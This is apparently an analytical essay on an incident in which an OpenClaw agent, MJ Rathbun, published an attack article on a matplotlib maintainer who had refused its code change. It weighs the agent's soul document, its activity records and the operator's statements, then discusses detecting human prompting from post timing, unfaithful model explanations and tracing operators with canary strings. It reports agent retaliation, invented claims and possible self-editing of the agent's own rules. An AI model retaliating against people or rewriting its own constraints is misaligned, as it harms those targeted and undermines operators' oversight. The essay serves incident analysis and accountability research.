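OpenClaw gives each new agent a default soul document, and Shambaugh published a comparison between that default and Rathbun's file. OpenClaw has since reworded the default. The earlier wording appears to survive in *soul.rs*, a source file from another agent project, RustyClaw, which modelled its own default on OpenClaw's and added a section on learning. The site skills421 reposted the opening lines from OpenClaw's GitHub page, and they match those in *soul.rs*.

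Rathbun's file has a second source, which Shambaugh's comparison doesn't cover. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* includes a prompt that users can paste into their agent to make it rewrite its soul document with more personality. Six lines in Rathbun's file follow that prompt almost word for word.

| Rathbun's file | Default, early 2026 | OpenClaw's rewriting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" | "You're becoming someone" | Nothing similar |
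| Never open with pleasantries; "Just fucking answer" | Skip pleasantries; "just help" | Never open with pleasantries; "Just answer" |
| "Have strong opinions"; stop hedging | "Have opinions" | "Strong ones"; stop hedging |
| "Don't stand down" | Nothing similar | Nothing similar |
| "Be resourceful"; ask only when stuck | "Be resourceful before asking" | Nothing similar |
| "Brevity is mandatory" | "Concise when needed" | "Brevity is mandatory" |
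| Call things out; "Charm over cruelty" | Nothing similar | Call things out; "Charm over cruelty" |
| Swear "when it lands" | Nothing similar | Swear "when it lands" |
| Be funny, without forced jokes | Nothing similar | Be funny, without forced jokes |
| "Champion Free Speech" | Nothing similar | Nothing similar |
| "Don't be an asshole"; "Everything else is fair game" | Four boundaries, one of them to ask before acting externally | Delete rules that sound "corporate" |
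| Tell the user about changes to the file | The same line | Nothing similar |

Lines like these are common among OpenClaw users. A soul document that sac916 (2026) posted on GitHub two weeks after the affair also opens its principles with "Just answer" and objects to "it depends". The swearing and bluntness in Rathbun's file are therefore poor evidence about this operator in particular. The lines with no known source are better evidence: the one about the God, "Don't stand down", "Champion Free Speech" and "The Only Real Rule".

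Rathbun's file also lacks two cautions from the default, which told the agent to be careful with anything public and to ask before acting externally when in doubt. The rewriting prompt may explain this, because it tells the agent to delete any rule that could appear in an employee handbook, and "ask before acting externally" sounds like such a rule. An operator could have lost the cautions by pasting in a prompt that OpenClaw's creator recommended, without ever deciding to drop them. The cautions may instead have been in another file, since OpenClaw's guide now advises users to keep operating rules in a separate file named AGENTS.md and use the soul document for voice. The guide also warns that an agent's tone in public replies should suit the setting.

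The prompt's date could help show whether Rathbun's file already contained those six lines when the agent wrote its article about Shambaugh. 蚁工厂 (2026), a technology blogger on the Chinese site Weibo, shared the prompt on 11 February, the day of the article, as the newest one from OpenClaw's author. If the prompt was only a day or two old by then, the lines were added either just before the article or in the six days between the article and the operator's message. In the second case, the agent was working from a different file when it wrote the article. The prompt may have circulated earlier, though, since "newest" doesn't give a date.

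### Who wrote them

A person probably typed the lines about the God and free speech, because they contain "Your a" and "1st ammendment", and language models seldom make such mistakes. The operator often makes them, as in a closing notice signed as Rathbun's operator and copied out by a Hacker News commenter, which contains "oversite", "indfinetly" and "permentatly".

"Don't stand down" has no spelling mistakes, but in the copy that Shambaugh printed, it is the only line with curly apostrophes instead of straight ones. Shambaugh had noticed the same difference between the operator's message (curly) and the agent's posts (straight), and he took it to mean that the operator had written the message in a word processor and pasted it. By that reasoning, someone may have pasted "Don't stand down" into the file too. This is weaker evidence for one line than for a whole post. Some models also produce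 curly apostrophes, and this agent ran on several models.

Two other lines look like the agent's work. Most of the file addresses the agent as "you", but in the line "If you're about to do something dumb, I'll say so", "you" means the user. The line on brevity has the same switch. In OpenClaw's prompt, the user is speaking ("If I'm about to do something dumb, say so"), and an agent rewriting that request in its own voice would naturally swap the pronouns. A person adapting the prompt by hand could do this too, but would have less reason to.

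So the agent most likely rewrote the file from a ready-made prompt, and a person added a few lines. Shambaugh thought a similar mix of human and machine editing most likely, but he counted the lines in an AI style as evidence that the agent's values had drifted through its own edits. If those lines came from OpenClaw's prompt, the agent may have typed them only because its operator told it to. Even a full edit history that recorded which account saved each change would attribute to the agent a change that the operator had requested.

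The file also contains an instruction for the agent to tell the user about any change to it. This line is standard in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, so it doesn't show that this operator wanted to monitor the agent, but it does bear on what they knew. The operator says they do not know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added or changed. If the agent was responsible, either it reported its edits and the operator didn't read the reports or has forgotten them, or it ignored the instruction and the operator may honestly not know. The operator may instead have written the lines themselves, and the misspelling "ammendment" favours that explanation for the free speech line. The agent's GitHub account was less than three weeks old at the time, so unless the operator had set up the agent well before opening the account, they would have had to forget their own additions very quickly.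 A careless person might do that, but the operator also has a reason to play down their part, as Shambaugh points out.

The agent could not have known who wrote its soul document, because it had only its files to go by. In its post about its configuration, it wrote, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me."

### Why the file fits more than one intent

An operator who wanted conflict would send an agent into projects run by volunteers, many of whom dislike machine-written contributions, and would want it to argue. The instruction "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you" prepares an agent for confrontation, which a tool for fixing bugs hardly needs. The operator also called the whole thing a "social experiment", which implies that people were its subjects. On the other hand, an operator looking for a fight had little reason to keep "Charm over cruelty" or to write "Don't be an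 asshole", unless they expected to publish the file one day.

A careless operator could have produced the same text by pasting in a popular prompt for fun and adding some encouragement. Users often tell a model that it is an expert in the hope of better work, and "scientific programming God" could be a jokey version of this. The free speech line might just reflect the operator's politics. But people did see, if only as a joke, that such changes could have side effects. In Indie Hackers' *OpenClaw的班味儿太重?* (2026), a user who shared the prompt on 14 February wrote that an agent seemed ready to rebel after the change, and that a friend's agent had refused the change.

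The agent could also have produced this configuration by editing the file itself. The file's last line invites it to, and the agent had spent time on Moltbook. Self-editing best explains the line "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you", since few people setting up a coding assistant would think to warn it about other AIs, but an agent that had been arguing with other agents might add that warning.

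The line "Don't stand down", which many readers took as the cause of the article, could instead be a reaction to the backlash. The agent's comment on the closed request drew 245 thumbs down, according to Longterm Wiki, and strangers were soon trying to steer the agent. The agent, or an annoyed operator, could have added the line about bullying at any time in the next six days. The operator says they cannot date the line, which leaves this possibility open.

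The rule against being an "asshole" is also hard to interpret. It could be a sign of good intentions, since the operator (or the agent) wanted some limit and the agent broke it. But it appears under the heading "The Only Real Rule", is followed by "Everything else is fair game", and seems to have replaced the default's more specific boundaries. A rule to ask before acting externally is easy to apply because publishing an article is plainly external, whereas a rule against being an asshole depends on the model's judgement of its own conduct. The article presented Shambaugh's refusal as discrimination, and a model that had cast itself as the victim could easily have classed the article as calling things out.

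A file with this many loose instructions can be used to explain almost anything an agent does, after the event. Shambaugh says the agent acted in line with its "core truths", and the article does fit the instructions about strong opinions, resourcefulness and calling things out. But the file also makes brevity mandatory and includes "Charm over cruelty", while the article ran to 1,100 words and attacked a volunteer's character. If the agent had thanked Shambaugh politely and moved on, readers could have explained that from the file too, by picking other lines. It would be better evidence if someone had predicted the article from the file beforehand, or could show that agents with this file write such articles more often than agents without it.

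### What the operator did not publish

The largest gap is the file's history. Without it, nobody can tell whether "Don't stand down" was there on 11 February. Shambaugh asked the operator what the file originally contained, but got no usable dates. A version-control system, which programmers use to keep every past state of a file, would have preserved that history, and OpenClaw's guide recommends keeping the instructions "versioned".

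Dated versions help only if outsiders can trust the dates. Someone who runs their own version-control system can backdate an entry, so an operator who wanted to be believed would lodge each version with an outside party as it was made. The operator could keep the text private by publishing only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, which nobody can match later with a different file. Adding a digital signature would prove that the holder of a particular key vouched for that version. Even then, an operator could sign a harmless-looking file and run the agent on another one.

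The soul document is only one of the files that OpenClaw loads. The agent's memory and daily logs might contain a grudge against matplotlib, a lesson from an earlier refusal or a note of the operator's wishes. The agent's post included more of its configuration, but Shambaugh warns that the post may be incomplete or inaccurate. An image of the machine's disk, taken at the time by someone other than the operator, would have shown what the other files contained.

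The operator's messages to the agent are missing too. The operator quoted several from memory, such as "respond how you want", which The Decoder also reported. A complete export from the chat service would show whether those were typical and whether the operator sent another on 11 February. The operator also did not identify which of several models was running when the agent wrote the article, and the same configuration file can produce mild behaviour in one model and aggressive behaviour in another.

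Nothing proves that the published file is real. Shambaugh concedes that it "may be completely made up". The agent's post contains the same text apart from the last several lines, but the operator controlled the machine and could have supplied both copies. The lines borrowed from OpenClaw's prompt make the file look like something an ordinary user would have had in February 2026, but a forger could have borrowed them too. The embarrassing parts don't prove that the file is real either. An operator who had ordered the attack would want them there, since a tame document would make it harder to believe that the agent had acted alone.

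A vendor's record of a single request from the night of the article, if the vendor kept one, could have filled most of these gaps. It would contain the soul document as it then stood, the other loaded files, recent messages and the name of the model. The operator's own records are probably gone, because the operator announced in the closing notice that they would delete the agent's machine and make its internals "unrecoverable".

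### Stated purpose and harsh personas

The soul document describes the agent as a coding agent but includes little else about its task. The benign purpose (find bugs in scientific software, fix them, submit the fixes) comes from a message the operator wrote after a week of bad publicity. An operator who had told the agent to target Shambaugh would have made the same claim just as easily, so the claim alone does little to show whether the harmful behaviour was designed in or emerged from well-meant goals.

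An agent's stated purpose is stronger evidence of intent when it predates the harm and the agent's behaviour is consistent with it. The public record gives some support for Rathbun's stated purpose. Rathbun submitted real code changes to several projects, and the one to matplotlib addressed a genuine issue with a plausible improvement. Someone who only wanted to provoke people could have done it with much less work. But an agent's general purpose is weak evidence about any single act, because an operator who sincerely wants bugs fixed can still tell the agent to retaliate on one occasion.

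A harsh persona is weak evidence that harm was intended, because many users want an assistant that swears and argues without wanting it to harm anyone. Stronger evidence would be an instruction that names an act, a target or an occasion, such as "if a maintainer refuses your code, write about them". Rathbun's file has no instruction that specific. "Don't stand down" comes closest, because it specifies an occasion (somebody pushes the agent around) and a response (push back), but it leaves the means to the agent. Most ways of pushing back are harmless, and the agent could have asked another maintainer for a second opinion.

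The absence of tricks to defeat the model's safety training is also ambiguous. An operator who set out to produce attacks might have included some, so their absence counts slightly in this operator's favour. But if plain instructions are enough to get such an article, a hostile operator would not have needed tricks.

### Running the same configuration again

Running an agent many times can test what its configuration tends to produce. A researcher would build a mock version of GitHub, so that no real person gets hurt, and load the published soul document into a fresh agent. The agent would submit the code change, a simulated maintainer would refuse it in Shambaugh's words, and the researcher would record what the agent did next. They would define harm beforehand, for example as publishing a text that attacks the maintainer by name. They would repeat the run several hundred times, because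 the same model can give different outputs from the same context.

The researcher can learn little from the rate alone, so they would change one thing at a time and compare the results. They could delete "Don't stand down", restore the default's line about asking before acting externally, or swap the model. Removing lines one at a time can miss an effect, since "Have strong opinions" might have the same effect once "Don't stand down" is gone, so it also helps to start from the default file and add Rathbun's lines one by one. Further runs could start with the default file and let agents edit it for ten days in a simulated Moltbook, to see how often they produce anything like Rathbun's file.

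Shambaugh based his odds for the different explanations on reading the file and the activity record, and he reports no repeat runs. One reader of his post had never seen Claude Opus keep up a character so well, even in simpler stories, and could imagine reproducing the article only by prompting for it. Repeat runs would test this.

Suppose a researcher does 100 runs and sees no harm. Let p be the true probability of harm in one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

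(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With 100 clean runs, the upper limit is about 3% (2.95% without the approximation). If the true rate were higher, 100 clean runs would occur less than one time in twenty. The data are compatible with any lower rate, including zero.

A rate far below 3% can matter a great deal. If the true rate were 0.1%, a test of 100 runs would show no attacks about 90% of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905), and the operator would then have felt safe. If 10,000 people each ran an agent with this configuration and each agent had one code change refused, about 10 agents would publish an attack. If each agent met 20 refusals, its chance of publishing an attack would rise to about 2%, and about 200 agents would do so. To lower the upper limit on the rate to 0.1%, a researcher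 would need about 3,000 runs without an attack.

In the Rathbun case, a few hundred clean runs of the configuration file would suggest that the file rarely leads to an attack like the published article, but they would not show that the operator ordered it. The public heard about this agent because it attacked someone, and among thousands of agents, one will eventually do something that rare without being told to. How likely it is that the operator ordered the attack depends on how often agents do this unprompted compared with how many operators would order it, which is presumably also a small share.

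Comparing two versions of a file takes many runs. If the full file led to an attack in 12 runs of 100 and the file without "Don't stand down" in 4 of 100, the difference of 8 percentage points would have a 95% margin of error of about 7.4 points, so it would barely stand out from chance. If the rates were ten times lower, at 1.2% and 0.4%, the researcher would need about 1,100 runs of each version to see the difference equally clearly. Testing every line also raises the risk of false alarms. Rathbun's file has about a dozen lines worth testing, and twelve independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold have a 46% chance of producing at least one apparent effect where there is none.

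Frequent attacks in test runs would be more informative than none. If the published file led to attacks in a third of runs, the article could be explained without a special order, and the operator could have discovered the danger in an afternoon, which would bear on whether they should have foreseen the harm. The rate would not show whether the operator chose the lines to cause trouble or because they found them funny, since the file would be the same in either case. It also would not rule out that the operator ordered the article that night.

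Repeat runs of Rathbun would also lack most of the original context. The agent published the article about eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity, and nobody outside knows what was in its context or memory files by then. A fresh agent that has read nothing and met no refusals is a different test subject. The researcher could try several invented histories, but if a result appeared only with some of them, the main question would be which history matched the real one.

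Vendors also retire old models, and a newer model will have had different training, which may include accounts of the affair. One Hacker News commenter observed that the episode was bound to enter the training data, and that later models might learn from it that agents that behave badly get shut down. A model that recognised the matplotlib request could behave well for this reason alone, so a careful researcher would use a different project, maintainer and code change. Each of these changes makes the test less like what happened on 11 February.

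## What activity records and statements reveal

Outsiders don't have the files that Rathbun was running on when it wrote about Shambaugh, but some of its actions that night are public. GitHub timestamps every comment and code change, so anyone can put an account's actions in order. When Shambaugh asked for help with this, a reader named Robert Lehmann sent him a spreadsheet showing how. Shambaugh built on the method to collect and publish a fuller set of data.

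### Rathbun's 59 hours

The agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, from the evening of Tuesday 10 February until the morning of Friday 13 February. It published the article about 8 hours into this 59-hour period, which also included the code change and the apology.

The agent's activity kept a regular pace for 59 hours, so it is very unlikely that one person was posing as the agent and typing everything by hand without sleep. Several people working in shifts could have done it, but it is hard to see why they would have bothered over a code change to a plotting library. Shambaugh called the record good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time, but added that someone might have started the session with instructions to hit back at people who tried to stop it. The record is just as compatible with that, because a scheduled run can carry out instructions that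 someone gave earlier.

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes agents that woke every 20 minutes for a week, about 400 times each, and each time followed seven steps that the researchers had written beforehand. Someone who saw only the timestamps would have found a steady schedule and no sign of a person operating the agents, although the researchers had designed the whole routine. The researchers also restarted some sessions by hand when a server ran short of resources or the platform limited requests.

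Rathbun's record has a similar gap. GitHub logs what the account did, but not what the operator typed to the agent privately. The operator admits sending at least one such message, a mild reproach after the agent reported the angry reaction to its comment and article. The agent apologised on the day the article appeared, so the reproach may well fall inside the 59 hours, but Shambaugh's reconstruction does not show it.

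The article's publication time is weak evidence of whether the operator was awake when it appeared. If the block began between six and midnight on Tuesday, the article appeared between two and eight on Wednesday morning, when the operator might have been asleep, depending on where they live. Shambaugh has found some clues to the location but has not shared them. He also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, but much of it consisted of replies to other people, so he thought the chart mostly showed when Americans were online.

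The intervals might help show what started the run. The operator says the agent used timers to check its mentions. If it reacted to the refusal at its next regular check, the timer probably started the run. If it reacted between two checks, somebody may have sent it a message. But the public data contain only the agent's actions on GitHub, and a run that researches a person and drafts an article can go on for some time before it leaves a trace there.

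### Speed, errors and style

The agent researched Shambaugh and published posts of about 1,000 words back to back, which Shambaugh considers too fast for a human working by hand. But a person using a chatbot could have done it in the roughly half an hour between the refusal and the article. The speed is therefore good evidence that a model wrote the text, but not that it did so without being asked.

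The factual errors are a little more informative. The posts contained obvious inventions that made the article easier to dismiss, so an operator who read a draft carefully might have removed them. This only weakly supports the operator's claim not to have read the article beforehand, because an operator might not know the facts of Shambaugh's career, and one who wanted to hurt him might not care about the errors.

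Shambaugh also lists signs of machine writing in the agent's posts: em dashes, bold type, headings and lists, short questions that lead into the next point, and a uniformly serious tone. The operator's post has spelling mistakes and a distinct voice, and is more rambling. The two almost certainly had different writers, which is evidence against the operator having written the article unaided.

Some readers thought a person had shaped the agent's output. The reader who suspected the operator of playing a character through the agent also thought the article differed too much in tone and concerns from the rest of its blog to be unprompted. Another reader noticed that a different agent had offered to correct typos on Rathbun's website, and he took the typos as a hint that a person was helping with the uploads. Neither argument is strong, because having its contribution refused for being an AI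 could by itself have changed the tone of the agent's blog, and an agent may copy a person's spelling mistakes from its own files.

An agent can also pick up its owner's manner without being told to. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, compared 10,659 agents on Moltbook, the social network for agents, with their owners' posts on X. On 37 of the 43 features measured, which included topics, mood and sentence length, an agent's score tended to rise with its owner's. The link persisted among agents whose owners had written no public description for them, so the researchers suspect that much of it comes from everyday use. The correlations were weak, with none above 0.18, so one can infer little about any single pair. But an aggressive article could still partly reflect the manner of an aggressive owner who never asked for one.

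### Separating human prompting from a timer

Shambaugh gave 5% odds that a human had merely pretended to be an AI, based partly on a study of Moltbook. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to tell from the timing of posts which agents had humans prompting them. Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents from the site's first fourteen days.

The method relies on the way OpenClaw agents visit the site. A timer wakes the agent at set intervals, which Li gives as four hours or more. The agent reads what is new, decides whether to post, and stops until the next time. Left alone, it should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a human can prompt it at any moment and break the rhythm. Li measured the irregularity with the coefficient of variation (CoV):

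CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts / mean interval

An agent with intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between posts has a mean interval of 4 hours and a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.2. Intervals of half an hour, half an hour, 1 hour and 14 hours have the same mean but a CoV of about 1.5. Li left out comments, because agents often write them in reaction to others, and intervals of less than a second, which suggest duplicates. Only the 9,838 agents with at least five posts had enough intervals to classify.

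| CoV | Li's reading | Agents | Share of those classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

The last row is evidently the source of the 54% that Shambaugh quoted as the share of activity by humans posing as bots. He rightly cautioned that it might include people prompting real agents, but the figure is a share of agents, not activity, and it covers only agents with five or more posts. The same agents make up just under 10% of all 55,932. "Human-influenced" means only that an agent posted at very uneven times, which Li attributes to prompting. The figure therefore gives little reason to think a human wrote the article about Shambaugh.

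Li also traced six themes that had alarmed or amused the press, including agents' claims to be conscious and their manifestos against humanity. None began with an agent in the autonomous group, and Li attributes four of them to humans. The manifestos are the closest parallel to Rathbun's article, because both are hostile texts published under an agent's name. The agent that posted the first manifesto had a CoV of 0.88, in the unclear range, so Li relied instead on the fact that such posts became about seven times rarer after the site had been offline for some days. The humans behind them may have given up, but the drop could also have happened because a few agents never came back.

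Li also used that interruption as the main test of the method. Moltbook went offline on 31 January, after security researchers found that its database was open to anyone. When it returned on 3 February, owners had to log their agents in again. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concluded that the irregular agents were the ones with humans at hand to reconnect them.

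This test has several problems. If every agent needed a human to log it in, a quick return shows that the owner was attentive, but not that the owner prompted the posts. The baseline of 36.9% does not match the 54.8% in the main result. Elsewhere the paper says the autonomous agents returned first because they needed no manual reconfiguration.

The outage could also have created some of the irregularity. Li puts its length at 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are nearly 68 hours apart. An agent that posted exactly every 4 hours, ten times before the outage and ten times after it, would have eighteen intervals of 4 hours and one of 68. Its CoV would be almost 2, so it would count as human-influenced despite its regular schedule. Li describes no correction for this. If the first agents back had mostly been active before the outage, the gap could account for part of the 87.7%.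 It cannot account for all the irregularity, because the autonomous share was at its lowest, 9.2%, in the days around the start of the outage.

### Why irregular timing need not mean a human

Even without an outage, an agent can post irregularly for reasons unrelated to prompting. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, agrees with Li that very regular posting is good evidence of automation, since a human is unlikely to post exactly on the hour, day and night, for a week. But an agent may also reply as soon as somebody mentions it, or try again later after the site limits its requests. Its owner may shut the laptop or run out of credit. The agent may also wake on time and decide not to post.

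Some agents with irregular timing are plainly automated. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) classed 99 of the 100 most active agents still running on Moltbook in early March as irregular. One had carried out 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. These agents worked in rapid bursts separated by long pauses, which produces a high CoV even if a script runs all of it. The comparison with Li's results is not exact, because Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts and set the CoV threshold at 0.7. They also describe a 30-minute timer where Li describes a four-hour one, and they found six changes to the site's instructions in 40 days. An agent that faithfully follows a changing schedule will look irregular.

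Two timing tests can also give different results for the same agents. To check that human-run accounts had not distorted their findings, Luo and colleagues applied Li's threshold to their sample, and it flagged 2,142 agents. They also tested for four signs of human control: few posts overnight, a silence of more than 12 hours, very uneven activity from hour to hour, and nearly all posts at the weekend. Only 942 agents showed three or more of these signs. They report these counts as 20.1% and 8.8% of their whole sample, but only about 4,200 agents had the minimum three posts the tests require. Of those, Li's threshold flags about half, close to Li's own result, and the other test flags less than a quarter.

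The time of day when an agent posts doesn't settle whether a person is directing it. Luo and colleagues found Moltbook posts spread almost evenly over the 24 hours, as one would expect from machines. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, cite a study that found peaks during American and European business hours and attributed them to human prompting. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports that each of the 20 most active agents was busier at some hours than others, and that several did most of their posting and commenting within two to six hours of the day. Such agents could still produce an even total if their owners lived in different time zones. An agent on a laptop that is open only in the evening will also post only in the evening, whoever decides what it writes.

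Li acknowledges several of these limits. The study could not check its labels directly because it had no sample of posts known to be prompted or unprompted. An operator could imitate a timer by scheduling prompts, and while the database was open, a stranger could post as any agent. Li also says the method cannot distinguish malicious manipulation from harmless testing or artistic performance, so evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere.

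The paper includes a case where machine-like timing is evidence of human design. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in the first part of the study, and when two of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li took this timing as a sign that one person was running all four accounts with scripts.

Applying the method to Rathbun would add little to what the 59-hour block already shows. Much of Rathbun's GitHub activity was replies, a kind of action that Li excluded. A low CoV would confirm that a timer was running, but a high one could simply mean that strangers commented a lot that week.

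### What the operator said

The operator's account is the only direct evidence of what they wanted. They deny ordering the attack or reading the article before it went up, and they describe giving the agent very little day-to-day guidance. They say they mostly sent it short questions, such as what code it had fixed, and replied to it in five or ten words. When the agent told them about the negative feedback, they say they told it only to act more professionally.

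In Shambaugh's reproduction of the denial, one line reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The operator probably left out a "not", since the line comes between two denials in a message with several other slips. Even so, the most important sentence, as written, means the opposite of what the operator presumably intended, and Shambaugh prints it without comment.

The operator is also vague about the most important moment. They write that when the agent mentioned a comment on one of its requests, they "usually" told it to respond without asking them. They do not say whether the agent told them about Shambaugh's refusal before it wrote the article, or how they replied if it did. If "respond how you want" was their usual reply, it was a careless habit. If they sent it that night, after the agent reported that a maintainer had refused its request, they knew about the dispute and let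 the agent handle it however it liked. That would still not be an order to attack, but it would make them more involved in the article than their account suggests.

Shambaugh guesses that they left the agent running for six days because they wanted to see how the experiment would turn out.

The operator had an obvious reason to play down their part, and a wish for attention would have given them another. OpenClaw agents were fashionable, and an agent that attacks a stranger on its own initiative gets far more attention than one that follows instructions. Shambaugh adds curiosity, ideology and trolling as possible reasons to pretend that the agent was autonomous. Money may also have been a motive. Somebody launched a cryptocurrency named after Rathbun an hour or two after the story took off on Hacker News, though Shambaugh thinks opportunists with no link to the operator were more likely responsible.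 An honest operator and a dishonest one would both have claimed that the agent acted alone, so the claim is weak evidence that it did.

Some of the conduct counts in the operator's favour. They came forward when they could have stayed silent. The agent made no other attacks and apologised for this one, which is not how a troll would usually behave, and there was little reason to expect the article to go viral. Shambaugh also sees the article staying up after the apology as a sign that no operator was present. But the operator says they were answering the agent's messages about the reaction to the article. If so, they probably knew about it soon after it appeared and left it online.

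The operator also admitted to hardly supervising the agent. Like the embarrassing lines in the soul document, this admission proves little. An anonymous person loses almost nothing by making it, and someone who had done something worse would have good reason to admit to carelessness instead.

Another episode in the same affair shows how knowing someone's name makes it easier to hold them accountable. The technology news site Ars Technica published an article about the case with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that its reporter's AI tool had made up. The site admitted this, the reporter apologised and took responsibility, and more than 1,300 readers commented on the statement. Shambaugh regards this as the system working, because people knew whom to blame. The anonymous operator's account would be more credible if they too could face consequences for lying. For example, they could give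 their name in confidence to someone both sides trust, or hand over a full chat log that could later be checked against the model vendors' records.

### What the agent said about itself

The agent's apology does little to explain the article, because the agent could have apologised whether or not its operator had ordered the attack. Models readily apologise when people criticise them, and the operator's reproach or a stranger may have prompted this apology.

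A later comment that the agent left in its website's code repository is more relevant to the cause. In the comment, quoted in Shambaugh's third post, the agent wrote that after the matplotlib incident it had received guidance to "work out issues with maintainers" and to "not waste tokens arguing". The agent wrote this before the operator made any public statement, so it somewhat supports the operator's later claim to have corrected the agent only after the incident. The support is limited because the operator controlled the machine that the comment came from.

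However, the guidance quoted in the agent's comment doesn't match the operator's account. The operator claims to have told the agent only to act more professionally ("That was it"). Either the operator sent more messages than they admit or remember, or the agent misquoted them. A misquotation is quite plausible, because the agent also gave its deployer's name as MJ, which is its own name. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and advised against putting much weight on it.

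An agent that can rely only on its files can be expected to make mistakes like this. If the operator gave an order in a chat that was never saved to those files, any later explanation from the agent would leave the order out, and it could not notice the omission.

The persona also affects how an agent describes itself. Lewis thinks the reflective tone in which Moltbook agents discuss their existence probably comes more from OpenClaw's instructions to reflect than from the models' training. In a 2024 experiment, Lewis created a character on an app for AI personas and designed it to apply existentialist philosophy to itself. Within hours it was posting as a malevolent AI bent on destroying cities. It continued even after Lewis pointed out that it couldn't write the simplest computer program, because it was writing what such a character would write. Similarly, Rathbun's filing of its article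 under "Counterattack" may be better evidence of the kind of story the model was continuing than of why it began.

### Whether explanations match causes

Researchers can test a model's explanations of its behaviour by controlling the cause themselves. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested two models that write out their reasoning before they answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Researchers gave them multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was very probably the cause. Claude acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer, on average, than reasoning that mentioned it, so the detail in an explanation is not a sign that it is complete.

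A model's later explanations of what it did can be wrong too. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the one.

Other results are more encouraging. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that a model's written reasoning revealed much more when the model had to work something out to use a hint. Lewis also cites an experiment by Binder and colleagues (2024) in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. So models seem to have some knowledge of themselves that an observer lacks, but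 it is patchy.

These tests used quiz questions, sums and older models, so their percentages do not transfer to an agent that has been running for days. The difference between simple and complicated hints may still apply. If the operator had ordered the article, the agent would have needed to use that order through several steps of research and writing, so its reasoning would probably mention it. A line such as "Don't stand down" is more like the professor's opinion, because it could make a hostile response more likely without appearing in the reasoning. A full transcript of the run would be fairly good evidence of whether the operator gave an order that night, but much weaker evidence of whether the persona was to blame. Transcripts can also be falsified, a problem that comes up again in the Hugging Face intrusion.

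Nobody has published the reasoning from the run that produced the article. The public has only what the agent wrote for others to read, and it wrote its apology and its comment about the operator's guidance after people had begun reacting to the article.

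## How an agent can be traced to an anonymous operator

Outsiders have no transcript of the run that produced the article, but at least one model vendor probably had most of one for a while. Each time MJ Rathbun chose its next action, OpenClaw sent the agent's context to the vendor whose model it was using, and vendors normally log such calls against a customer's account. Shambaugh couldn't connect the article to an account and didn't even know which vendor to ask. The AI Incident Database's *Scott Shambaugh* page lists both the operator and the underlying model as unidentified. The vendor might have found in its logs the commands that published the article, but it had no reason to open that session rather than any other.

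In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) propose a technical method for tracing agents to their operators. They accept that investigators can already solve single cases by combining platform records, server logs, payment trails and court orders. But they worry that every case needs its own investigation across several organisations, and that agents will cause incidents faster than people can investigate them. Even in the Hugging Face intrusion, the attacker's identity emerged only when separate investigations at two companies came together. A simpler obstacle for someone in Shambaugh's position is that few people would go to court over a blog post.

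### Placing a signal and searching the logs

Whatever an agent reads normally goes into its context, and from there to the vendor. Anyone who can get a distinctive piece of text in front of the agent can therefore get it into the vendor's logs. Chocron and colleagues call such a signal a canary. Once a victim has reported an agent, the procedure has four steps:

1. An authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, places a signal in content that the agent will read and notes when the agent reads it.
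2. It sends the signal and a narrow time window to the vendor, with which it already has an authenticated arrangement.
3. The vendor searches the calls its customers made in that window. For each call, the log contains the text sent, the text returned, the time, the session and the account.
4. If the vendor finds the signal, it warns or suspends the account's owner, or gives the account details to the authorised body where the law allows.

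Victims cannot start a search themselves. This keeps vendors from receiving too many requests and stops private individuals from snooping, but Shambaugh would have had to find an organisation willing to act for him.

Placing the signal is easy when an agent answers messages. Rathbun checked GitHub for mentions and replied to comments, so during the six days before the operator came forward, GitHub's staff could have put an invented reference code in a comment and waited for the reply. If an agent doesn't accept messages, the authorised body has to predict where it will go next and leave a marked page or file there that records when the agent opens it. The researchers only approximated this indirect version in their tests.

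A signal in a public place also reaches bystanders. Two readers of Shambaugh's third post reported that people had covered Rathbun's GitHub pages with a test string that makes Anthropic's models refuse to continue. They thought this was why chatbots often broke off when Shambaugh asked them to research his case. If they were right, a vendor searching for that string would have found Shambaugh's chats as well as the agent's calls. Searching a narrow time window reduces this problem, and so does putting the signal where only the agent is likely to look.

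### Exact text and signals carried by meaning

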